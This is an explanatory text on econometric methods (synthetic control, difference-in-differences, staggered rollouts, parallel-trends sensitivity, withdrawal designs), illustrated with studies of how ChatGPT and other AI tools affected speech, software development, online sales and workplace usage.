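A synthetic control has to match both the level and the movements of the treated unit. Difference-in-differences allows the levels to differ, but it needs parallel trends and usually weights all comparison units equally. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that combines the two. The method weights the comparison units so that their average runs parallel to the treated units before treatment, and it gives more weight to earlier periods that resemble the later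 ones.

The choice between these methods can change the estimate a great deal. Using the same data, Arkhangelsky and colleagues estimate that California's programme cut yearly cigarette sales by 27.4 packs per person with difference-in-differences, 19.8 with a synthetic control and 13.4 with the combination.

Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, applied the same three methods to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared 120 countries that had access to ChatGPT from the start with 27 that did not. In the table, asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

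| Per 100,000 people | Baseline | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads of code ("pushes") | 742 | +899* | +595 | +646* |
| Software projects | 1,098 | +1,657* | +465 | +205 |
| Developer accounts | 527 | +579* | +14 | +52 |

The estimates in the difference-in-differences column are implausibly large. They imply that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developers soon after it came out. A likelier explanation is that the countries with ChatGPT had more developers to begin with. If accounts grow by 20% everywhere, a country with 1,000 gains 200 and a country with 100 gains 20, and difference-in-differences counts the extra 180 as an effect of ChatGPT. Weighting the countries and quarters removes about nine-tenths of the apparent effect on accounts.

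The effect on uploads remains, but a rise of 87% over the baseline is also too large to take at face value. The countries without access were an unusual group. They included Russia, which was at war, and China, which dropped its zero-Covid restrictions within days of ChatGPT's release. Quispe and Grijalba count the whole last quarter of 2022 as treated, although ChatGPT was available for only the final month. They describe 13 quarters of data, two of them treated, but their results table has 2,352 observations, which is 16 quarters for 147 countries. The study usefully shows how much the method matters, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

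### Words as the units

ChatGPT reached most of the English-speaking world at once, so no country can serve as a donor for the English language. Yakura and colleagues therefore treated words as the units. Their treated words are those that ChatGPT uses much more than people do, and their donors are words that it uses about as often as people do. They first posted the study in 2024, and the 2026 revision uses a larger collection of podcasts.

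The researchers started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. A host who reads from a script may be reading text written by ChatGPT, which would be evidence only of copying. The researchers therefore used software to keep episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, then applied a second filter that checked for hesitations, repetitions and corrections. They trained this filter on 399 episodes that people had rated, and it was about 90% accurate on episodes held back for testing. After both filters, 824,634 episodes remained.

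They also transcribed everything themselves with a single program. In YouTube's ready-made transcripts, the word "um" became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription software. A researcher who missed this might have mistaken it for a change in how people spoke.

To measure ChatGPT's taste in words, the researchers took scientific abstracts and asked three OpenAI models to polish, improve or rephrase them. For each word they compared the share of texts containing it, p, before and after the edit:

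GPT score = ln[p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

A score of zero means that the models barely changed how common the word was. In one set of abstracts, GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380. At that rate, a word found in one in 1,000 human abstracts would appear in about 280 in 1,000 edited ones. "Delve" had the highest combined score. Another language model checked the meanings of the high-scoring words in the podcasts, so that mentions of Taylor Swift would not count as uses of the adjective "swift".

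The researchers chose the donor words for "delve" in three steps. First, they removed the 20 words closest to it in meaning. If people say "delve" where they used to say "explore", "explore" becomes rarer because of ChatGPT, and using it as a donor would exaggerate the effect. Second, they kept only the half of the remaining words with GPT scores nearest zero. Third, they picked the 100 words whose monthly popularity had been most similar to that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release.

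The resulting synthetic "delve" is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with six other words making up the rest. The method needs words whose frequency moved like that of "delve", even if they seem unrelated to it. Choosing words with similar meanings would make the comparison worse.

A synthetic control can still be distorted by coincidences. Yakura and colleagues found that "pandemic" and "vaccine" became much rarer after 2022 as people talked less about Covid, and "dose" may have declined for the same reason. That would lower the synthetic control and exaggerate the estimated effect on "delve". However, "dose" has a weight of 20%, so it would have to fall by more than four-fifths to produce the reported effect on its own. Over-fitting is also a risk, since the pool has 100 donors and only 72 months to match. The researchers smoothed the monthly figures before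 fitting to reduce this risk.

### What happened to "delve"

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. None of the 100 placebo words had a result as extreme, so the p-value was 1/101, or 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 donors. With only ten donors, "delve" still had the most extreme result, but the p-value rose to 1/11, or 0.091. Two other ways of choosing or weighting the donors gave p-values of 0.050 and 0.040. Removing the ten podcasts that used "delve" most barely changed the rise.

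The results for other kinds of podcast are weaker. The table gives the gap between "delve" and its synthetic control, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | p | November 2025 to April 2026 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | 0.010 | −15% (−35 to 8) | 0.248 |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | 0.059 | −11% (−40 to 31) | 0.485 |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | 0.040 | −30% (−50 to 3) | 0.069 |
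| Sample from all topics | +9% (−15 to 32) | 0.218 | −35% (−57 to −7) | 0.050 |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | 0.663 | −38% (−68 to 13) | 0.208 |

Only science and technology shows a convincing rise. The p-values are one-sided, counting only placebo words that rose by as much, so business would probably miss the 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The pattern makes sense, because people who talk about technology for a living probably read more of ChatGPT's prose than sports commentators do. But the sample from all topics comes closest to describing podcasts in general, and its 9% could easily be chance.

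Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then declined. Yakura and colleagues describe it as dropping below its level before ChatGPT, but the science and technology data don't establish that. The gap there was −15% with a p-value of 0.248, which is compatible with a simple return to normal. The evidence for a drop below the earlier level comes mainly from the all-topics sample, which never showed a clear rise. Perhaps people who had never picked up the word began to avoid it, or perhaps the synthetic control, fitted to data from before December 2022, had become unreliable by 2026.

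The researchers offer two reasons for the decline. Newspapers and social media had made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. The first seems to explain the timing better, because the decline began around the free release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and GPT-4o still multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 40. OpenAI's models stopped overusing the word only with GPT-5, in August 2025.

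### Beyond one word

"Delve" was already the most famous ChatGPT word, so testing it alone would prove less than testing words chosen by a rule. Yakura and colleagues therefore estimated how much the growth of each of 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts, relative to its synthetic control, changed when ChatGPT came out. Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 sped up (13 clearly) and 8 slowed down (2 clearly). On average, the 36 words grew about 7% a year faster than before, compared with about 1% for the whole vocabulary. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the words, the top group's average rarely exceeded 3%.

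They also report that the typical word in this group peaked about 50% above its synthetic control. Measuring at the peak tends to exaggerate the difference, because random noise alone can push a word above its control at some point.

Ranking words by GPT score matters because many words changed in frequency for other reasons. When the researchers ignored the scores and looked for the clearest changes, they found a fall in "pandemic" and a rise in "gpu" and "python", which reflect what people were talking about. "Meticulous" and "boast" have no obvious connection with AI or the news. The words ChatGPT avoids hardly changed in frequency, although one might expect them to become rarer if its influence explains the rise of "meticulous" and "boast", perhaps because imitation adds words to people's speech without removing any.

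A false-date test, which repeated the analysis for 28 earlier months, supports the timing. The average change for the 36 words was close to zero at the false dates, and the change at the real release date was larger than at any of them. This gives a p-value of 1/29, or 0.034, which is again the lowest possible. Each window covers three and a half years and overlaps heavily with the next, so the 28 results are far from independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

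The researchers found a similar rise of "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, though speakers often prepare such talks in writing. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, by Geng, Chen and colleagues, also reports that words typical of language models became more common in talks at machine-learning conferences.

An independent study of unscripted speech found more mixed results. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025. Twenty words associated with AI became moderately more common overall, while 87 of their synonyms showed no significant change. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the other study's figure, but with roughly 30 uses before and 50 after, the rise was not statistically significant. "Crucial" fell by 25%,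 although it rose in Yakura and colleagues' analysis. The studies may not contradict each other, because a word already in decline can rise relative to its synthetic control just by declining more slowly than the control. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise or the language was changing anyway.

### The experiment

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment alongside the podcast analysis, in which 496 participants each played twelve rounds of a game. In each round, a chatbot described a picture and the participant had to pick it out from six. The chatbot had hidden instructions to use only one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug". After each round the participant described the picture aloud.

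During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new pictures for an imaginary future player, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When they later had to choose between the two words, 63% of their choices matched the chatbot's.

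When the researchers asked whether anything about the chatbot's language was unusual, only 15 of the 496 people (3%) had noticed the pattern. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the chatbot was merely echoing words these people already preferred.

People also pick up words from each other in conversation, and the researchers describe the two effects as similar in size. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can influence speech in a familiar way, without people noticing. It does not show how long the effect lasts, since it took place in one sitting.

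### Were the donor words really unaffected?

Yakura and colleagues call this the "binding assumption" of their design and say they can't guarantee it. ChatGPT could in principle have shifted all of English a little, including "arc" and "convey". They argue that even if it did, the difference between high-scoring words and neutral ones still reflects ChatGPT's preferences.

This is a persuasive defence of the claim that ChatGPT influenced speech, but a weaker defence of the 44% figure. A general change in podcasting might raise or lower the use of many words, but it is hard to think of one that would favour the particular words that OpenAI's models insert into abstracts, starting when ChatGPT appeared. The 44% figure is less secure because ChatGPT may also have affected the donor words. In the worked example, an affected donor turned a true effect of 3 into an estimate of 2, and donor words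 can cause the same kind of error in either direction. For example, technology podcasts may have spent less time on Mars after 2022 because they were discussing ChatGPT. The resulting fall in the use of "Mars" would widen the gap even if nobody had learned a word from ChatGPT. The placebo test gives some protection, because a general shift in topics would also disturb the placebo words, and "delve" still stood out from all 100. The safest reading is that ChatGPT made "delve" more common in these podcasts for a while, by an amount that the study measures only roughly.

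### An unusually easy case

Even this rough answer depended on favourable circumstances. For about 18 months, most chatbot users were using the same model, GPT-3.5. Its release was sudden, and podcasters could not have anticipated the date. The researchers could measure the model's distinctive vocabulary separately from the podcasts, so they knew in advance which words should become more common. They also had thousands of other English words from which to build a comparison, and six years of recordings on which to match them.

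Someone studying loneliness or political opinion has neither of the last two advantages. They have no material for a synthetic comparison, because loneliness does not come in thousands of kinds with a few hundred unaffected by chatbots. The first advantage is also gone, because people now divide their time among several companies' models.

This method has become harder to apply, even to vocabulary. GPT-5 overuses few of the old signature words, and it makes "delve" slightly rarer in the abstracts it edits. If GPT-5 had been the first popular chatbot, it could have influenced people's speech just as much, but researchers would have had far fewer words to look for.

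## What can be learned when an AI reaches some people earlier than others?

AI systems often spread in stages. A company gives a chatbot to one office before another, or some firms buy a tool a year before their rivals do. Researchers can compare the early users with the people still waiting, who usually resemble them more closely than people in another country would.

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to make this comparison. In an invented example, a company gives a chatbot to its Leeds call centre but not yet to its York one. The outcome is the number of calls each employee resolves per hour, and month 0 is the first month Leeds has the chatbot.

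| Month | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 13 | 14 |
| York | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Gap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Gap minus the gap in month −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Between months −1 and 2, Leeds improved by 4 calls an hour and York by 2, so the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 calls an hour. Leeds's permanent lead cancels out, and so does anything that helped both offices equally, such as a better phone system.

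The estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that Leeds would also have improved by 2 without the chatbot. Nobody can observe whether that is true. As in the GitHub study, the estimate also depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or percentage terms. If Leeds would have improved by 25%, as York did, the effect would be only 1.5.

Researchers usually show the last row of the table, with margins of error, in a graph called an event-study plot. If the groups were moving together before month 0, the points for those months should lie near zero. The later points show how the effect develops.

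### How positive effects can add up to zero

Real rollouts have many groups and many dates. Researchers have often put them all into one regression, known as two-way fixed effects:

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + β·D_it + e_it

Here α_i is a fixed level for each unit, λ_t is whatever changes for everyone in period t, D_it is 1 if unit i has the AI in period t and 0 otherwise, and e_it is the remaining error. β is supposed to be the average effect of having the AI. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) reports that about a fifth of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used a regression of this kind.

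The regression can fail badly when units adopt the AI at different times. In this example, two groups of equal size would have had outcomes of 0 in every period without the AI. Asterisks mark the periods in which a group has the AI.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0 | 1* | 3* |
| Late group | 0 | 0 | 1* |

The true effects are 1, 3 and 1, an average of 1.67. The regression's estimate is exactly 0.

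With two groups and three periods, β is the average of two difference-in-differences comparisons. From period 1 to period 2, the early group gains 1 and the late group gains nothing, so the first comparison gives 1. From period 2 to period 3, the late group gains 1 and the early group gains 2, so the second gives −1. The second comparison uses the early group as the control, even though that group already has the AI and the AI's effect on it is still growing. The regression subtracts that growth as if it were a background trend.

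De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille express the same result as a weighted sum of the true effects. The early group's first effect has a weight of 1, the late group's effect has ½, and the early group's second effect has −½:

1 × 1 + ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = 0

The negative weight arises because the regression separates the AI from the fixed levels by predicting each group's exposure from averages. The prediction is the group's average exposure plus the period's average, minus the overall average. The early group has the AI in 2/3 of its periods, everyone has it in period 3, and half of all the entries in the table have it, so the prediction for the early group in period 3 is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. Its actual exposure is 1, which is less than predicted, so the regression puts this fully exposed group on the comparison side. In de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's example, the early group's effect in period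 3 is 4 instead of 3, and the estimate is −½ although every effect is positive.

The problem disappears if the effect arrives at once and then stays constant. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains that the regression for a staggered rollout then gives a proper average, even if the effect is larger in some groups than in others. An immediate, constant effect is a bad assumption for AI, because people take time to learn what a tool is good for and companies keep replacing the model behind it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor and found faster development in the short term and more complicated code in the long term. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) points out that negative weights are also most likely when there are few periods before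 adoption or when most units eventually get the treatment. A popular AI tool can easily meet both conditions.

### Comparing only with people who are still waiting

The remedy is to stop using units that already have the AI as comparisons. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna set out the best-known version in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They first estimate a separate effect for each group g, defined by when it adopted, in each period t:

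ATT(g, t) = (change in group g from period g − 1 to t) − (change over the same periods in units still without the AI at t)

ATT is the average effect of treatment on the treated. In the example, ATT(2, 2) = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, which is correct. The method can't estimate effects for period 3, because everyone has the AI by then. If a third group never gets it and stays at 0, then ATT(2, 3) = 3 and ATT(3, 3) = 1, which recovers all three effects. Their average is 1.67. Grouping them by time since adoption gives 1 in the first period and 3 in the second, which is an event-study plot without the regression's error.

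Several other estimators follow the same principle. Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham use a regression with a separate term for each group in each period relative to adoption. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille compare units whose treatment has just changed with units whose treatment has not. Imputation methods estimate the unit and period levels from observations without the AI and use them to fill in the missing outcomes. They have the same limit because, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) notes, once every unit has the treatment, no untreated observations remain for estimating the period's level. A staggered rollout can therefore reveal an AI's effects only while some people still lack it. If everyone has the AI after a year, these methods cannot estimate its effect in the third year.

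All of these methods still need parallel trends.

### Why passing a test proves little

Researchers normally defend the parallel trends assumption by looking at the pre-adoption estimates in an event-study plot. If those estimates are close to zero, the groups were moving together before adoption, and it seems reasonable that they would have continued to do so without the AI.

Clear divergence before adoption is a good reason to distrust a study, but failing to find any is much less informative, because the pre-adoption estimates are often too imprecise to reveal it. A researcher could easily find no clear divergence and then report an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, but the offices that get it gain one point a month on the others both before and after adoption, and each estimate has a standard error (its typical random error) of 2 points. Measured against the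 last month before adoption, the estimate for three months earlier would average −3 points and would be statistically significant in a standard test only about a third of the time. By the sixth month with the chatbot, the same drift would produce an apparent effect of 6 points, which would be significant about 85% of the time.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, add that analysing the data only when it passes such a test introduces its own statistical distortion. Even a precise test can't detect something new that arrives together with the AI, and neither can a false-date test. For example, a manager might buy a chatbot and reorganise the shifts in the same week.

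### How unequal could the trends have been?

Rambachan and Roth replace the pass-or-fail test with a calculation of how much damage unequal trends could do. Let δ_t be the difference between the groups that would have developed by period t without the AI. Parallel trends requires it to be zero after adoption. Their weaker assumption limits how fast it can change:

|δ_{t+1} − δ_t| ≤ M̄ × (the largest such change between neighbouring periods before adoption)

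The researcher chooses M̄. A value of 1 means that the groups drift apart no faster after adoption than they did in their worst period before it. Rambachan and Roth call this a natural benchmark when the data cover similar lengths of time before and after adoption.

Suppose the largest monthly change before adoption was 0.5 points and the estimated effect in the first month is 2. With M̄ = 1, the true effect lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The range reaches zero only at M̄ = 4, so the drift would have to be four times as fast as anything seen before to explain the whole estimate. But the bounds widen with time. An estimate of 2 in the fourth month could hide four months of drift, or 2 points in all, so even with M̄ = 1 the true effect could be anywhere from 0 to 4. (These figures leave out random error, which the full method adds.)

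A different version suits groups that diverge slowly and steadily. It lets the slope of the drift change by at most M from one period to the next. Setting M to zero extends the old drift in a straight line and subtracts it. In the example of the useless chatbot, this removes all 6 points.

No data can show which value of M̄ is right, and an unusual event at adoption could make the trends diverge by more than any value based on the past allows. The calculation does show how large the difference in trends would have to be to account for the result.

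### Coding tools in 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happened when software firms adopted AI. Their data came from Jellyfish, a company whose product lets managers track their engineers' work. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million events, including code changes, completed tasks and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

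The design compares firms that had adopted an AI tool with firms that adopted later or not at all. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence. They argue that the timing is partly accidental, because a purchase must pass security checks, legal approval and a pilot. These take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. This is plausible, but it explains the delays better than it explains which firms set out to buy an AI tool.

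They estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions, and for agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| After the firm adopted | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30%* |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9%* | +20%* |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5% | +23%* |
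| Tasks and projects completed | Small rise | Small rise |

For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton used a model that predicts how long an engineer would need for each task to check whether the tasks had become bigger, and found no sign that they had. Most of the missing gain seems to have been lost at code review, where reviews took longer and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, describes a similar pattern in other research, where developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more software.

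Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce. For engineers the limit is 13.8%, so their result is consistent with a firm having shed a tenth of its engineers.

Engineers at firms without a licence may have used AI through personal accounts, and many at firms with a licence may not have used it. Either would make the estimates smaller than the effect of using the tools. But neither explains the difference between the estimates for code and output, because both measures come from the same firms.

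According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a November revision of the study covers 655 firms up to August 2026. It finds that agents raised lines of code by 44% and completed tasks by 13.7%, the latter on the borderline of significance. The time from submission to approval rose by 56%. The new estimate for completed tasks is above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. The two results may not conflict, because the revision uses five more months of data and a different set of firms. Agents may have improved, or firms may have learned to use them. But the change is a good reason to read "ruled out" as applying only to the tools and months in the data.

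### Online sellers who signed up

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect. A leading Chinese e-commerce platform built AI into the software that sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 the AI could write listings and produce images and videos, and from July it could also help with pricing promotions, finding suppliers and answering customers. Sellers got one month free and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

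The platform's records show what each seller asked the AI to do and what the seller sold each month from October 2023 to July 2025. Barwick and colleagues focused on shops with annual sales below 5 million yuan, about $700,000. They paired adopters with similar sellers who did not adopt and compared how their sales changed, a method called matched difference-in-differences. Adopters' monthly sales rose by 51.6% relative to non-adopters' and their orders by 47.0%, so almost all of the growth came from more orders rather than larger ones. The smallest shops gained most in percentage terms.

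Sellers chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who did may also have been about to add products, buy advertising or give up a day job. Matching can pair sellers who look alike in the platform's records, but it can't account for plans the platform never recorded. The price also makes the result look suspicious. If paying $14 a month raised the typical shop's sales by half, it would be hard to explain why so many sellers went without the tool. They may not have heard of it, or they may have had less to gain. It is also possible that part of the 51.6% reflects the greater ambition of the sellers who adopted the tool rather than its effect.

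Barwick and colleagues report that an instrumental-variable analysis confirms their results. An instrument is something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with sales, so the researcher can use only the part of adoption that it explains. The analysis is valuable support if the instrument has no other connection with sales, but the researcher has to argue for that assumption, as with parallel trends.

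Competition could also inflate the estimate. If an adopter wins 25 orders from a seller without the AI, the gap between them grows by 50 although total sales haven't changed. To see whether adopters were just taking customers from others, Barwick and colleagues looked at whole product categories. In categories where buyers and sellers had been short of information, which is where the researchers expected AI to help most, existing firms sold more, new firms entered and more new products appeared. This makes it unlikely that all of the growth came from competitors, but it doesn't show how much of the 51.6% did.

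### A company that counted queries

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Chinese medical-device company that required its staff to use AI. In March 2025, the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and research staff, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for repeated failures.

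By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. Of the employees who were active in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Daily use more than doubled in the last days before the deadline. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31% were either unrelated to work or word-for-word repeats of a query the same employee had submitted earlier that month.

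In July, after complaints, headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced this in a memo rather than a formal notice, and branches disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched in July, 8 switched later in the year and 15 kept enforcing the old target through December. The researchers could therefore compare branches using the new target with branches still using the old one.

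| Effect of the lower target, per employee per month | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | 5.8 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | 3.1 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | 4.6 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | 3 points |

Fewer repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the decline. Gong and colleagues got similar results with Sun and Abraham's estimator and found no clear divergence between the branches before the switch. Employees in branches that had not switched continued to cluster around 200 queries, so news of the lower target doesn't seem to have spread to them and biased the comparison.

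The finding that people mainly dropped useless queries is convincing, but the data don't show that useful ones were unaffected. The estimated fall of 2.7 useful queries a month has a standard error of 4.6, so it is compatible with a loss of nearly 12, from roughly 60 in the branches that switched. Allowing each branch its own straight-line trend made the estimated loss larger and marginally significant.

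The sales result is more surprising. It rests on 6,064 monthly records from sales staff in only eight branches, though it held when any one branch was removed and in a test designed for small numbers of groups. Even an employee who made 100 fewer queries a month, at two minutes each, would save only about three hours, or 2% of working time, which doesn't easily explain 7% more sales. Gong and colleagues suggest that a lighter end-of-month rush may have freed sales staff when it mattered, or that sales staff put the AI to better use, but the researchers can't separate these explanations. The effect could also be real but smaller, since the plausible range runs from about 1% to 13%.

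### Imposed and chosen adoption

When people choose an AI for themselves, they often adopt it while something else is changing. A classic example of this problem in economics is Ashenfelter's dip. People tend to enrol in job training after their earnings fall, so when earnings recover, as they often would have anyway, the training seems to have worked. Similarly, if a shop owner tries an AI tool after a bad month, the tool could get credit for a recovery that would have happened without it.

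When a rollout is imposed from above, users' own reasons don't determine its timing, which makes the medical-device study more credible on this point than the study of sellers. The timing still isn't random, because a branch that eases an unpopular target quickly may be better run in other ways, or may relax other rules in the same month. Before the change, employees in branches that later switched submitted 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in branches that never did. That difference is nearly a third, but with only 42 branches it is not statistically significant, so the groups pass the standard check for similarity. The coding study falls between the other two, since each firm chose its tool but most individual engineers did not choose the date.

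Voluntary and imposed rollouts also reveal different effects. Barwick and colleagues estimate the effect on sellers who wanted the AI. Sellers who stayed away might gain much less from it, in which case the estimate would overstate the effect of switching it on for everyone. An imposed rollout includes reluctant users, so its effect is closer to what an employer or a government needs to know, but those users are also the most likely to pretend to use the AI.

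### What gamed usage does to an estimate

Researchers often measure exposure to an AI by counting how much people use it, and faked use can bias the resulting estimate in either direction. Suppose each useful query saves a minute and 31% of queries are useless. An employee with 200 recorded queries has 138 useful ones and saves 138 minutes. Dividing by 200 gives 0.69 minutes per query, which understates the time a useful query saves. But a researcher who measured one minute per query among volunteers and multiplied it by the 200 queries in the company's log would estimate that the AI saved 200 minutes, which is too high.

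The error is worse when usage varies because people are under pressure to fake it. In the medical-device company, the higher target produced about 29 more queries a month and roughly 7% lower sales. Fewer than 3 of those extra queries were both new and related to work. A researcher who had only the query totals, and who used the target as a source of variation in AI use, would conclude that using AI makes people worse at selling, when the data actually show the effect of having to fill a quota.

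Gong and colleagues could tell the difference because they had the full text. Usage statistics from most companies are counts of queries, active users or tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Researchers who rely on such counts need to know whether anyone was paid, ranked or fined according to them, and when that began. If a company introduces a usage target halfway through a study, its counts will rise suddenly, even if employees make little use of what the AI produces.

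## Does taking the AI away reveal what it had changed?

Once everyone has an AI system, researchers can no longer use its staggered rollout to compare people who have it with people still waiting for it. But people can still go without it for a while if a regulator bans it, its servers fail, or researchers pay them not to use it. Zhao and colleagues expect studies of these interruptions to become more necessary as people who have never used AI become harder to find.

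The timing of a withdrawal is also easier to trust than that of voluntary adoption, because users don't choose the date of a ban or an outage. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Beyond Code* for studying a sudden loss of ChatGPT instead of its gradual spread. The argument is sound, but it supports only an estimate of the effect of losing the AI now, which can be quite different from the effect of having had it for a year.

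### Losing an AI is not the reverse of getting one

Suppose a programmer fixes 10 bugs a week with an AI and would be fixing 8 if she had never had it. The accumulated effect of the AI is 2 more bugs fixed a week. If the AI vanishes tomorrow, the number she fixes will depend on how using it has changed her.

| What using the AI did | With the AI | After losing it | Never had it | Effect of losing it | Accumulated effect of having it |
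|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that lasts | 10 | 8 | 8 | −2 | +2 |
| Taught her better habits | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | +2 |
| Let her skills decay | 10 | 6 | 8 | −4 | +2 |

A withdrawal study compares the first two columns of numbers. It gives the right size only in the top row, where use leaves nothing behind. In general,

with AI − never had it = (with AI − after losing it) + (after losing it − never had it)

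and the last bracket, the part that survives withdrawal, is invisible to a study in which everyone has already used the AI.

Experiments that include people who never had the AI can measure the effects that remain after it is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-5, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. That group solved 57% of those three, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74%.

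Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass that test by asking it for the answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before anyone had the assistant, and the gap shrank to 71% for participants who had been given the assistant against 77% for those who hadn't. Participants still did worse without the assistant after using it for a session of about 15 minutes, though nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

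Benefits can also last after the AI is taken away. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants who had used an AI on a task did modestly better on follow-up questions without it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. The assistant had already taught the agents to work faster, so someone who studied only those outages could have concluded that it was useless.

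One system can have both kinds of effect. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes a small experiment with 61 students. Their extra creativity disappeared when they lost ChatGPT, but their ideas remained unusually similar to each other's.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after addressing the authority's concerns. The dispute was unrelated to how much code Italians were writing, so economists treated the block as a natural experiment and studied it using GitHub's public records.

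| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the ban began | Five working days | Four working days | Eight weeks, four of them after the ban ended |
| Overall result | Releases halved for two days in one group | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% during the ban |
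| Newer accounts | No significant fall in releases | Output up by about 10% at first | Output down 15.2% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) before the ban ended. One of their measures was releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days, from an average of 2.4%. The drop had disappeared by the third working day they examined. It was the only significant effect among the 16 in their main table, which covered four measures of activity, two groups of users and two periods.

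The same researchers have since replaced the paper that reported this halving of output. The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found no significant overall effect on output. Without ChatGPT, users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks), but less experienced users produced more, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One explanation the researchers offer is that ChatGPT often gave these less experienced users faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty. Even if that is right, it applies to a chatbot from the spring of 2023 and is little evidence about today's coding agents.

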